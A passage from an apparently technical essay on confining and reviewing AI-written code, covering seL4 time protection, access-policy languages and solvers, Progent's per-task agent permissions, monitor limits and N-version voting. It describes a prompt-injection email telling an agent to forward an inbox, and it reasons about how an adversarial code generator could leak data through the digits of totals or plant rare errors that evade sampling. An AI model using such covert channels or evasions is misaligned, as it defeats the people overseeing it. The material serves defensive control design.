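Time protection closed nearly all the channels that Ge and colleagues tested. On x86, the second-level cache still leaked about 0.05 bits per attempt, down from 2.7. They attribute the remaining leak to the *prefetcher*, a part of the processor that loads data it expects a program to need, because the leak nearly disappeared when they switched the prefetcher off.

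The design also requires that only one domain runs at a time, even on a machine with several cores. Otherwise two programs could signal to each other by competing for the connection to memory. Ge and colleagues think this is probably impossible to prevent on current hardware. Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Time Protection*, states that complete time protection is not possible on present hardware.

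Researchers at ETH Zurich have therefore added an instruction called `fence.t` to an open-source RISC-V processor. It clears all the hidden state in a core and takes at least a fixed amount of time. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, report that the instruction increases the chip's area by 0.4% and closes every known timing channel within the core.

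### A proof still in progress

seL4's existing proofs leave out timing, but Heiser and Klein (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, expected to be able to prove time protection on hardware that meets a stated contract. The idea is to avoid reasoning about time at all. Buckley and colleagues instead track the set of addresses that a domain might touch, and require this set to stay inside the domain's own share of memory. If it does, and the hardware clears everything else, one domain's activity cannot affect another's speed.

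Buckley and colleagues proved that any kernel meeting these requirements provides time protection, but did not complete the proof that seL4 meets them. While preparing that proof, they found a flaw in the 2018 design by Ge and colleagues. At every switch, the design loaded the small amount of data that all copies of the kernel share into the cache, to leave the cache in the same state each time. This doesn't work reliably, because manufacturers rarely document how a cache chooses which data to discard. Buckley and colleagues now think the kernel could avoid the problem by sharing only public scheduling data and always reading it in the same order.

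Connecting this work to seL4's existing proofs has been difficult. Many of those proofs depend on a step changing nothing, but the step now makes a change when it records each address it touches. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, counts more than 685 places where the original approach still broke the proofs after earlier repairs. The researchers have since changed their approach. The work also stopped when funding ran out, and restarted in 2025. The programme for September's seL4 Summit (2026) still described the verification as "ongoing efforts".

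The first version of the proof covers only domains that never communicate, so it would exclude the invoice program, which has to send ledger entries. Even a one-way message can leak information back to the sender, since the time it takes to send can depend on what the recipient has been doing. Sison's group has built messaging that should prevent this, and Sison lists verifying it among the next steps.

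### Examine once, or too closed to examine?

There is a reasonable case for accepting these layers as part of the TCB. Millions of systems use the same few compilers and processors, so the work of examining them can be shared widely. In the earlier comparison of review effort, these layers add to the fixed effort *CK*.

This argument works well for compilers because their source is often public and independent people can compare the outputs without trusting one another. They can repeat the comparison when a compiler changes.

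It is weaker for hardware. Few outsiders can inspect the design of a commercial processor or the software in its management engine. Manufacturers leave details such as cache behaviour unspecified so they can change them in the next model, and an examination of one chip may not apply to its successor. Wide use also lets one flaw, like those behind Spectre, expose many systems at once.

Open designs could help. The Munich company PlanV plans to verify the hardware that implements `fence.t`, and a RISC-V group is considering adding the instruction to the standard. *Guillotine* (2025) proposes designing the processor, memory, network card and storage together with the software that confines a powerful AI model, partly to prevent side channels. For now, these are mostly plans and prototypes.

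A company that cannot examine its hardware can still give the invoice program a computer to itself, so that no other program is there to time its effect on the cache. The invoice program could still signal through the timing of its ledger entries, but the company could limit this by releasing them in batches of fixed size at fixed times. A separate computer costs more than a compartment on a shared one, and the company still has to trust that computer's processor and firmware to confine the program.

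## Reviewing the policy instead of the code

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft published a download link meant to give access to one dataset. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the link's token gave full control of an internal storage account and exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data. The policy allowed this access, so nobody had to break the isolation between accounts.

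A company that stops reading most of its code has to read its policies closely. This can be a good trade, because a policy is usually much shorter than the code it governs, and software can answer some questions about the policy exactly.

### Writing a policy down

On seL4, the policy is the initial distribution of capabilities. Designers can describe it in capDL, listing the kernel objects a system needs and which parts of the system hold capabilities to which others. seL4's *Capability Distribution Language (capDL)* explains that the description states only the desired result. A separate loader makes the system calls that produce it, so one proof about the loader can serve many systems. Without such a loader, programmers write setup code for each system, which *Secure architectures on a verified microkernel* calls tedious and error-prone.

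According to seL4's *capDL Loader*, the proof shows that the loader produces the described system if the description meets certain conditions on its form. The exception is that some extra capabilities stay inert in the loader's own space after it ends. Reviewers who read only the shorter Microkit description also depend on its translation into capDL, which the proofs in *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* cover.

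These descriptions determine which components can communicate. A rule about who may approve a payment needs a different kind of language, such as Amazon's Cedar. A Cedar request specifies who wants to do what to which object, and under what conditions. Cedar allows the request if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon checks the engine that makes these decisions. The developers wrote a 1,673-line model of it in Lean, a proof assistant, and proved seven properties, including that an applicable `forbid` rule always blocks a request. The production code has 15,693 lines of Rust, and no proof connects it to the model. Instead, the developers run both on millions of random inputs every day and compare the answers. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed 21 more. The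 engine is part of the TCB of every application that uses it, so those applications rely on code that is heavily tested but not proved correct.

### Asking what a policy allows

Rules that look reasonable one at a time can combine badly. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of a company that lets finance managers pay invoices during business hours and at no other time. Each invoice also needs approval, unless the manager sends the request from inside the corporate network. A plausible policy has two rules:

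```
permit: finance manager, business hours, approved invoice
permit: finance manager, corporate network
```

The second rule also lets a manager on the corporate network issue payments at midnight. The exception should have lifted only the requirement for approval:

*finance manager and business hours and (approved invoice or corporate network)*

A solver can find this mistake. Let *A(P)* be the set of requests that policy *P* allows, and let *R* be a simple limit, such as "no payments outside business hours". The tool asks whether:

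*A(P) ⊆ A(R)*

If the answer is no, the solver can return a request that breaks the limit, such as the midnight payment. A yes answer covers every possible request, whereas a test covers only the requests someone tried. Checking in both directions shows whether two policies allow exactly the same requests. *Cedar* (2024) suggests using this two-way check to confirm that a reorganised policy grants the same permissions as before.

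Cloud providers' policies can be analysed in a similar way. Zelkova does this for Amazon's cloud, and other research tools estimate how permissive a policy is (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026, *AutoCedar*). In principle, an analyser could have found that the Microsoft token allowed access to more than "this dataset only", but somebody would first have had to write that limit down.

### Rules for an AI agent's tool calls

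An AI agent needs different permissions for each task, so a fixed policy tends to be too broad for some tasks and too narrow for others. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), an AI model writes a policy for each task. The rules allow or forbid calls to particular tools with particular arguments, and ordinary software blocks any call that no rule allows.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

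1. The model writes the first policy from the user's request alone. It allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack. The model proposes permission to read emails and post to Slack. A solver finds that the new policy allows calls that the old one did not, so this *expansion* needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits posts to that name. This is a *narrowing*, which takes effect automatically.
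4. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to Eve. Even if it fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver identifies another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

The approver's job is difficult because the legitimate request in step 2 and the malicious one in step 4 both came from text in an email.

With GPT-4o, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% succeeded with it. On ASB, another benchmark, Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests approved every expansion of the policy automatically, so they do not measure the benefit of refusing one. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval.

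*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people still make mistakes writing such rules by hand, and that automatic updates depend on prompts an attacker might get around. The solver's check addresses the second problem only if somebody rejects the bad expansions. It also can't detect that the first policy was already too broad.

### How policies and approvals fail

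Many published policies contain basic errors. Mostofa and colleagues collected 228 GitHub repositories that use the policy languages Cedar, OpenFGA or Rego. Depending on the language, between 40.6% and 55.7% of the developers' policies failed the language's own validator, which checks things like syntax and types. These failure rates don't measure how many policies grant too much access, because an invalid policy may fail to load, and only 166 of the repositories showed signs of deployment.

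However, some errors do allow unintended access. Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error during evaluation. If a programmer writes `pwner` instead of `owner` in a `forbid` rule, the rule may block nothing. The validator can catch this misspelling, but it would accept a correctly written rule that is too broad.

Other automated tools often miss such a rule too. Vatsa and colleagues point out that a memory error can crash a program regardless of what its developers intended. But one user reading another's record is a defect only if the policy was supposed to prevent it, and the code may not state that policy anywhere.

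A permission prompt leaves part of the policy to be decided at the moment of use, when people often approve without reading. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives this as a reason for sandboxing, which cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of prompts, though most of those prompts were probably for safe commands.

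Hyrax, a software vendor, describes a test that comes closer to measuring an error rate. Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse over time. It missed the other 116, and an adversarial generator would look for commands of that kind.

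Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. People may therefore pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a stream of small ones. If so, they should do better at reviewing a whole policy than at approving its consequences one command at a time.

### Policies that AI writes

If an adversarial generator writes both the code and the policy, it can grant its code the permissions it needs, so someone else has to check the policy. Current models make enough mistakes that this check is needed even when the generator is not adversarial.

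Zhou and colleagues gave models 375 written requirements and one attempt to write a policy for each. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% of them, but only 33.6% of its policies passed every check of what they allowed. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar every time, and 30.7% of its policies passed every check. An automated pipeline produced the checks, and people and AI models reviewed only a sample of them, so some failures may reflect different readings of an ambiguous requirement.

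Missing prohibitions are a particular danger. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model working directly in Rego included all the necessary deny rules in three of eight cases, while a method that divided the work into steps did so in seven. The model's most common failure overall was producing no usable policy, which is less dangerous than omitting a deny rule.

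Precise feedback helps a model correct its policies. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model that got 42.9% of policies right on its first attempt. When they told it which checks had failed and gave examples, a second attempt raised this to 64.0%. When they told it only that it had failed, the second attempt added about two percentage points.

AutoCedar uses such feedback and separates what people review from what the model writes. It turns each requirement into a short Cedar condition, which a person or another AI model approves. From these conditions it calculates *floors*, requests the policy must allow, and *ceilings*, limits on what the policy may allow. The model then writes the policy, and a solver checks it against the floors and ceilings.

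Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 cases with independently produced reference policies. Its policy matched the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Another 19 policies passed all of AutoCedar's checks but were wrong because their floors or ceilings were wrong. In 17 of these, a floor required the policy to allow something the reference denied. So nearly a tenth of the policies that passed the solver's checks were incorrect, mostly because they were too permissive. The study did not measure how well people approve the conditions.

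Reparo needs no approved target. One AI model writes a policy from an application's code, comments and documentation, and a different model writes test requests from the same material. The policies gave the expected answer in 98.2% to 99.6% of tests for OpenFGA, 82.0% to 86.5% for Cedar and 76.3% to 80.2% for Rego. People who examined 390 of the tests judged 91.5% to 96.9% of them correct. Both models could be misled by the same comment, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that a policy is correct.

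These percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be ranked. But none is high enough for a company to accept an AI-written policy without reading it when one mistake could expose all its invoices. A person can write a few firm limits, have a solver check the policy against them, and read the parts of the policy that the limits don't cover.

### Counting the lines for an invoice service

Suppose the invoice program from the first section has grown into an AI-written service of 300,000 lines. All the line counts for this service are invented. The company runs it on seL4 and wants two properties:

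- Money leaves only in payments that a manager has approved.
- Invoice data leaves only in payment orders to the bank and in monthly totals for an outside accountant.

The service has four main parts, plus a small declassifier that releases the totals:

| Part | Lines | Permissions | Does a reviewer read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 90,000 | Receive invoices, send entries to the ledger | No |
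| Ledger | 110,000 | Store entries, supply the report generator, propose payments | No |
| Report generator | 98,100 | Read the ledger, send totals to the declassifier | No |
| Payment mediator | 1,500 | Send signed payment orders to the bank | Yes |
| Declassifier | 400 | Send totals in a fixed format to the accountant | Yes |
| Permission list | 60 | — | Yes |
| Payment rule | 40 | — | Yes |

The reviewer reads 2,000 lines, less than 1% of the service. If each line takes ten times as much effort as an ordinary line, the review takes as much effort as reading 20,000 ordinary lines, a fifteenth of the effort of reading everything.

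The payment rule requires a signed approval that matches the payment's invoice, payee and amount, and it forbids paying an invoice twice. Managers sign approvals on their own devices, and the mediator checks the signatures. If the mediator instead relied on the ledger's record of whether a manager had approved a payment, the ledger's 110,000 lines would become part of the TCB for payments.

The company also relies on parts that others have examined: seL4, the compiler, the hardware and firmware, the signing library, and the software on the managers' devices. The reviewer does not check these again for each service, but a fault in one could still break a property. The policy also permits a payment for the wrong amount if the parser misreads the amount and a manager approves it.

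If the service runs as ordinary processes on Linux, the company has the same material to read but must trust more inherited code. Isolation depends on a kernel with more than 40 million lines of source code and no proof of correctness. The company might accept this if it worries only about mistakes. If the generator may be adversarial, the 298,100 unread lines could contain an attack on one of the kernel's flaws. The company would then have to read those lines too, or put the components in stronger compartments such as microVMs.

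A permission added for convenience can weaken the design on seL4 as well. Suppose developers give the report generator a network connection so that it can email its reports. This changes one line of the permission list, but the report generator can read the whole ledger, so keeping invoice data inside the system now depends on all of the generator's code being correct. The payment property still holds, because the bank accepts only orders with the mediator's signature.

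| Design | Lines to read | Inherited isolation kernel |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, narrow permissions | 2,000 | About 10,000 lines, with a proof |
| Linux, honest mistakes only | 2,000 | More than 40 million lines, no proof |
| Linux, adversarial generator | 300,100 | More than 40 million lines, no proof |
| seL4, report generator with network access | 100,100 | About 10,000 lines, with a proof |

### What to review after a change

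Policies tend to grow because developers request a permission when a program fails at once without it, but nobody asks to remove an unused permission that causes no visible problem. Narrow permissions also take work to maintain, which gives developers a reason to request one broad permission instead of several narrow ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

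How much the company has to review again depends on which part changes:

| Change to the invoice service | What needs another review |
|---|---|
| AI rewrites the parser with the same permissions | Nothing for these two properties |
| Managers may delegate approvals | Payment rule, and any mediator code that checks the delegation |
| The report generator needs exchange rates from a website | The new permission, and everything the report generator can read |
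| The accountant needs totals for each supplier | Declassifier, and whether the new totals reveal too much |
| The mediator supports a second bank | Mediator, its permissions and the payment rule |
| The company upgrades the isolation kernel or processor | Whether the proofs cover the new combination |

In the first row, AI can rewrite 90,000 lines without adding to the review. The exchange rates need more care, because a permission that is harmless alone may be dangerous when combined with one granted years earlier. Doubling the number of permissions from 24 to 48 raises the number of possible pairs from 276 to 1,128. The effort of reviewing each permission, *p* in the earlier comparison, can therefore rise as *M* grows. Tools that trace connections or compare whole policies can check the combinations, but only against limits that somebody has stated.

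Recording why each rule exists can reduce the work of reviewing a policy. AutoCedar links every condition to the sentence it came from. When a reviewer corrects one condition, only the affected parts need approval again, and the solver then checks the new policy against the whole revised target.

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to risk. Deleting a `forbid` rule makes a policy shorter but can allow more requests. A reviewer should look for requests that the new version allows and the old one did not. For Cedar policies, a solver can find an example. A change that only narrows access cannot newly allow a payment that the payment rule forbids, but it could stop the company from paying its suppliers.

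## Harm that stays within granted permissions

A ledger component with permission to write monthly totals can write wrong ones. The isolation kernel will deliver them, because writing a wrong total uses the same capability as writing a right one. The main objection to relying on confinement is that it cannot prevent such errors. The objection is correct, although other small trusted components can catch some wrong outputs if they have the information to recognise them.

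### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the limits of any mechanism that watches a program run and stops it before it breaks a rule. Isolation kernels, reference monitors and firewalls work this way. Compilers and proof tools instead examine the program's text, so they can draw conclusions about all its possible runs.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It begins in the first and moves to the second when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it.

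A monitor has no information about what the program will do later, so every violation has to become certain at some definite step. Schneider shows that this restricts monitors to *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. If *σ* is a run and *σ[..i]* is its first *i* steps, a safety property meets this condition:

*If σ breaks the rule, then for some i, every run that begins with σ[..i] breaks it too.*

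A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the invoice service eventually pays every approved invoice. However long an invoice has waited, the service could still pay it tomorrow, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Schneider gives a similar example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block the seller from doing anything except delivering the service the customer paid for, but it cannot stop the seller from doing nothing.

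A deadline turns the payment rule into a safety property, because a missed deadline is a definite failure. The monitor still cannot enforce the rule, since the deadline will pass even if it stops the program. A monitor that can hold actions back is slightly more powerful than the ones Schneider studied, and could keep the customer's money until the seller delivers.

A monitor can, in principle, catch a wrong total. Schneider mentions a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values. This is a safety property, and a monitor can check it by keeping a running sum. An isolation kernel lets a wrong total through because it has neither the entries nor the rule for adding them up.

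### Rules that compare several runs

A monitor that watches one run at a time cannot enforce some rules, because no single run can break them. Suppose the report generator is allowed to send the accountant two totals, for travel and for office supplies. It sends travel first if the company owes money to a certain supplier, and office supplies first if it does not. The order leaks whether the debt exists, but either order is allowed, so the monitor finds nothing wrong. The leak shows only when someone compares a run in which the debt exists with one in which it does not.

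Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such rules *hyperproperties* in 2008, as Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, recounts. Let *T* be the set of all runs a program can produce. An ordinary property *P* is a set of acceptable runs, and a hyperproperty *H* is a set of acceptable sets of runs:

- The program satisfies *P* if *T ⊆ P*.
- The program satisfies *H* if *T ∈ H*.

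Noninterference is a hyperproperty because it compares runs that differ only in their secrets, as *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) explains. A limit on average response time is another hyperproperty, because one slow run does not break it.

Stopping a program can create a leak. If the report generator chose the order of the totals at random, the order would reveal nothing. But if a monitor then stopped every run in which the order did not match the secret, the order in the remaining runs would reveal the secret. Removing runs never violates a safety property. Information flow systems enforce stricter rules in place of noninterference. These rules can be safety properties, which is why a monitor can check them.

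### Ten defects in the invoice service

The table applies these limits to the AI-written invoice service, and assumes that the company has added flow control to its design.

| Defect | What stops it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parser reads another company's files on the same server | Isolation | It has no capability for them |
| Report generator opens a network connection | Isolation | It has no capability for the network |
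| Ledger proposes a payment that no manager approved | Mediation | The payment mediator finds no signed approval |
| Ledger proposes paying an invoice twice | Mediation | The payment rule forbids it |
| Report generator copies bank details into a log that outside support staff read | Flow control | The label on the details keeps them out of the log |
| Report generator hides data in the last digits of the totals | None completely | The declassifier accepts any number in the right format |
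| Ledger rounds tax wrongly | None | It may write the amounts |
| Parser skips the last page of long invoices | None | It may send the entries it has |
| Report covers only the months in which costs fell | None | Every figure in it is correct |
| Ledger stops working on the last day of the month | None | The system can restart it but cannot make it work |

Half of these defects get through, but that proportion depends on which examples were chosen, not on how often each kind occurs.

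The leak through the last digits is slow. If the accountant receives 20 totals a month and the report generator can freely choose the last two digits of each, the generator can send about 133 bits a month, or 16 characters. That is too little for a set of invoices but enough for a password. The declassifier could shrink the channel by rounding every total to the nearest hundred.

### Checking the answer

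One reply to the objection is to check each result instead of reading the code. A *certifying algorithm* makes this possible by producing a *witness* with its answer, which is evidence that a much simpler program can check. The certificates that solvers write for proof checkers are witnesses.

Suppose four payments have left the company's bank account without reference numbers, and the ledger has to match as many as possible to invoices. Each payment can settle one invoice, and the amounts and dates narrow down the choice:

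| Payment | Invoices it could settle |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B |
| 2 | A, B |
| 3 | A, B |
| 4 | B, C, D |

The ledger matches payment 1 to A, 2 to B and 4 to C, and reports that nobody could match more than three. Its witness is the set of payments 1, 2 and 3. The checker then does two things:

1. It confirms that the table allows each of the three matches and that no payment or invoice appears twice.
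2. It confirms that payments 1, 2 and 3 can settle only two invoices between them. At least one of the three must therefore stay unmatched, so three matches is the maximum.

In general, if *S* is a set of payments and *N(S)* is the set of invoices they could settle, at least *|S| − |N(S)|* payments stay unmatched. A theorem in graph theory guarantees that, for some *S*, the best answer leaves exactly this many unmatched, which proves that no answer can do better. The search may need elaborate code when there are thousands of payments, and AI can rewrite that code any number of times, but the checker stays a few dozen lines long.

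The checker confirms only what its rule covers. Matching payment 1 to B and payment 2 to A would also pass, although at most one of the two matchings reflects what happened. If the parser misread a date, the checker would approve the best match for a table that contains the wrong date. No witness can show that a report is fair, because nobody has defined fairness precisely enough to check.

Where no witness exists, people can compare a random sample of results with the originals. If the parser misreads 1% of invoices, a sample of 300 will include at least one error about 95% of the time. Sampling works well against accidental errors like these. But an adversarial generator could write a parser that misreads one invoice in 10,000, perhaps those of a single supplier, and a sample of 300 would then contain no misread invoices about 97% of the time.

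### Invariants, limits and reversals

A mediator can also check an *invariant*, a relation that must hold after every change. In the invoice service, a small component between the parser and the ledger could add up the entries as they pass and reject any monthly total that differs from its own sum. This catches addition errors in the ledger. It also closes the leak through the last digits, because the report generator can't vary a total that has only one acceptable value.

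The check still accepts a total built from wrong entries, and someone has to state the rule exactly. For example, if 100 items cost €0.99 each and the tax is 20%, rounding the tax on each item to €0.20 gives a total tax of €20.00, while rounding once at the end gives €19.80. Either result could be correct, depending on the tax rules, and a mediator can enforce only the rounding rule that someone has written down.

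For errors that no check recognises, the company can limit the damage. If the payment mediator refuses to send more than a fixed amount each day, then:

*greatest loss ≤ daily limit × days until somebody notices*

If the daily limit is €20,000 and the company compares the accounts once every five working days, it could lose at most €100,000. Comparing the accounts daily reduces this to €20,000. The company can also keep mistakes reversible by holding payments for a day before sending them and by correcting ledger entries with new ones instead of overwriting the old ones.

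Limits work poorly against small errors, because a ledger that overpays 500 invoices by €0.50 each stays far below any sensible daily maximum. The formula also assumes that somebody eventually notices the harm. The company cannot reverse a leak, so it has to rely on prevention to protect secrets.

### Several versions of the same program

Engineers have long hoped to catch wrong results by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote, a method called *N-version programming*. It works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. In a million random tests, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

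*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 screening tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same case in 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Many of the failures came from the same mistake. Part of the specification requires the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, and the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is a radius of 8, the faulty programs wrongly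 report that the points don't fit, and a vote among them gives the same wrong answer.

Voting still cut failures from an average of 387 per program to an average of 131 per group of three, taken over every possible group. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence to date that the method is useful. However, one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the individual failures. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times, so much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad version. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases.

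Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. They measured how much of the possible benefit voting delivered:

*effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability) / (reliability if independent − average reliability)*

| Versions voting | From different models | From the same model |
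|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Across all groups of five models, voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Changing the prompt made little difference, and failures coincided even more on unusual inputs. The most reliable pair of models did no better than the best model alone (0.97 against 0.98). Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, so newer models may behave differently.

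For the invoice service, a second version is better used as an alarm. If two ledgers written by models from different developers disagree on a total, the mediator can hold the payment until a person reviews it. This would catch many mistakes that appear in only one version, but not a misreading of the tax rules that both share. It also fails if one adversarial model writes both versions, because it can put the same defect in each.

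### Reading the code that decides the result

The company can also keep ordinary review for the code whose output matters most. Suppose 600 of the ledger's 110,000 lines calculate tax and totals. Reading them is enough only if the other lines cannot alter the result. The 600 lines therefore need their own compartment, which receives entries and returns totals, and the declassifier must accept totals only from that compartment. Confinement then reduces how much of the ledger the company has to review, but it still has to read those 600 lines.

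How much code a reviewer can skip depends on the property being checked. Those 600 lines determine whether the totals match the entries, but whether the totals match the invoices also depends on the parser, which has another 90,000 lines.

AI reviewers are weakest on this kind of code. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI reviewers on changes that had introduced known vulnerabilities. On average, they found 73.1% of the memory-safety flaws but only 51.5% of the logic errors. Part of the gap is due to V8, a browser component that contained about a third of the logic errors and on which the reviewers did badly overall. Outside V8, each reviewer still found a smaller share of the logic errors than of the memory-safety flaws, by 4 to 22 percentage points.

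People also find such errors hard to identify. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites 34 practitioners and researchers who considered most bugs in AI-written code easy to identify, except for misunderstandings of the task, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases.

### What share of defects confinement could address

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant count. Automatic code checkers found 484,366 new issues in 302,579 AI-authored changes to public projects. Of the issues, 89.3% were *code smells*, patterns that make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. The rest were 28,931 correctness issues and 22,687 security issues.

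Security issues make up 44% of the issues that are not smells, but confinement cannot deal with all of them. The most common, with 8,677 cases, was *path traversal*, in which an outsider may be able to make a program open a file outside the intended folder. A compartment that contains no other files makes this mostly harmless, and it can also block the 607 cases of code that starts other programs. These two types make up 18% of the issues that are not smells. A compartment helps much less with the 591 risky database queries, because the program has permission to use the database.

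Bug reports from users give a far lower figure. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, classified 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI:

| Kind of bug | Share |
|---|---|
| Functions that do not work as intended | 67.0% |
| Usability and display | 17.9% |
| Compatibility | 7.6% |
| Performance | 5.9% |
| Security | 1.7% |

These bugs are in tools that write code, not necessarily in code that AI wrote. Users also report only the failures they notice, and they usually don't notice leaks.

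The estimates therefore run from about 2% to 44%, which is too wide a range for planning. The higher figures are probably too high for defects in general. Automatic checkers have no specification, so they cannot detect a wrong total. Of the correctness issues that Liu and colleagues counted, 82% were undefined names. When the researchers checked a sample of the reported issues by hand, about 14% were false alarms.

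The figures also vary with the models and the setting. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found more high-risk vulnerabilities in AI-written code than in human code. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found security warning signs in 2.9% of pull requests by AI agents, a lower rate than in human ones.

A share of defects also doesn't measure a share of harm, since one leaked customer list can do more damage than a thousand display bugs. These counts all come from ordinary development, but an adversarial generator with information that its code will run without a network connection would likely put the harm in the totals the code computes.
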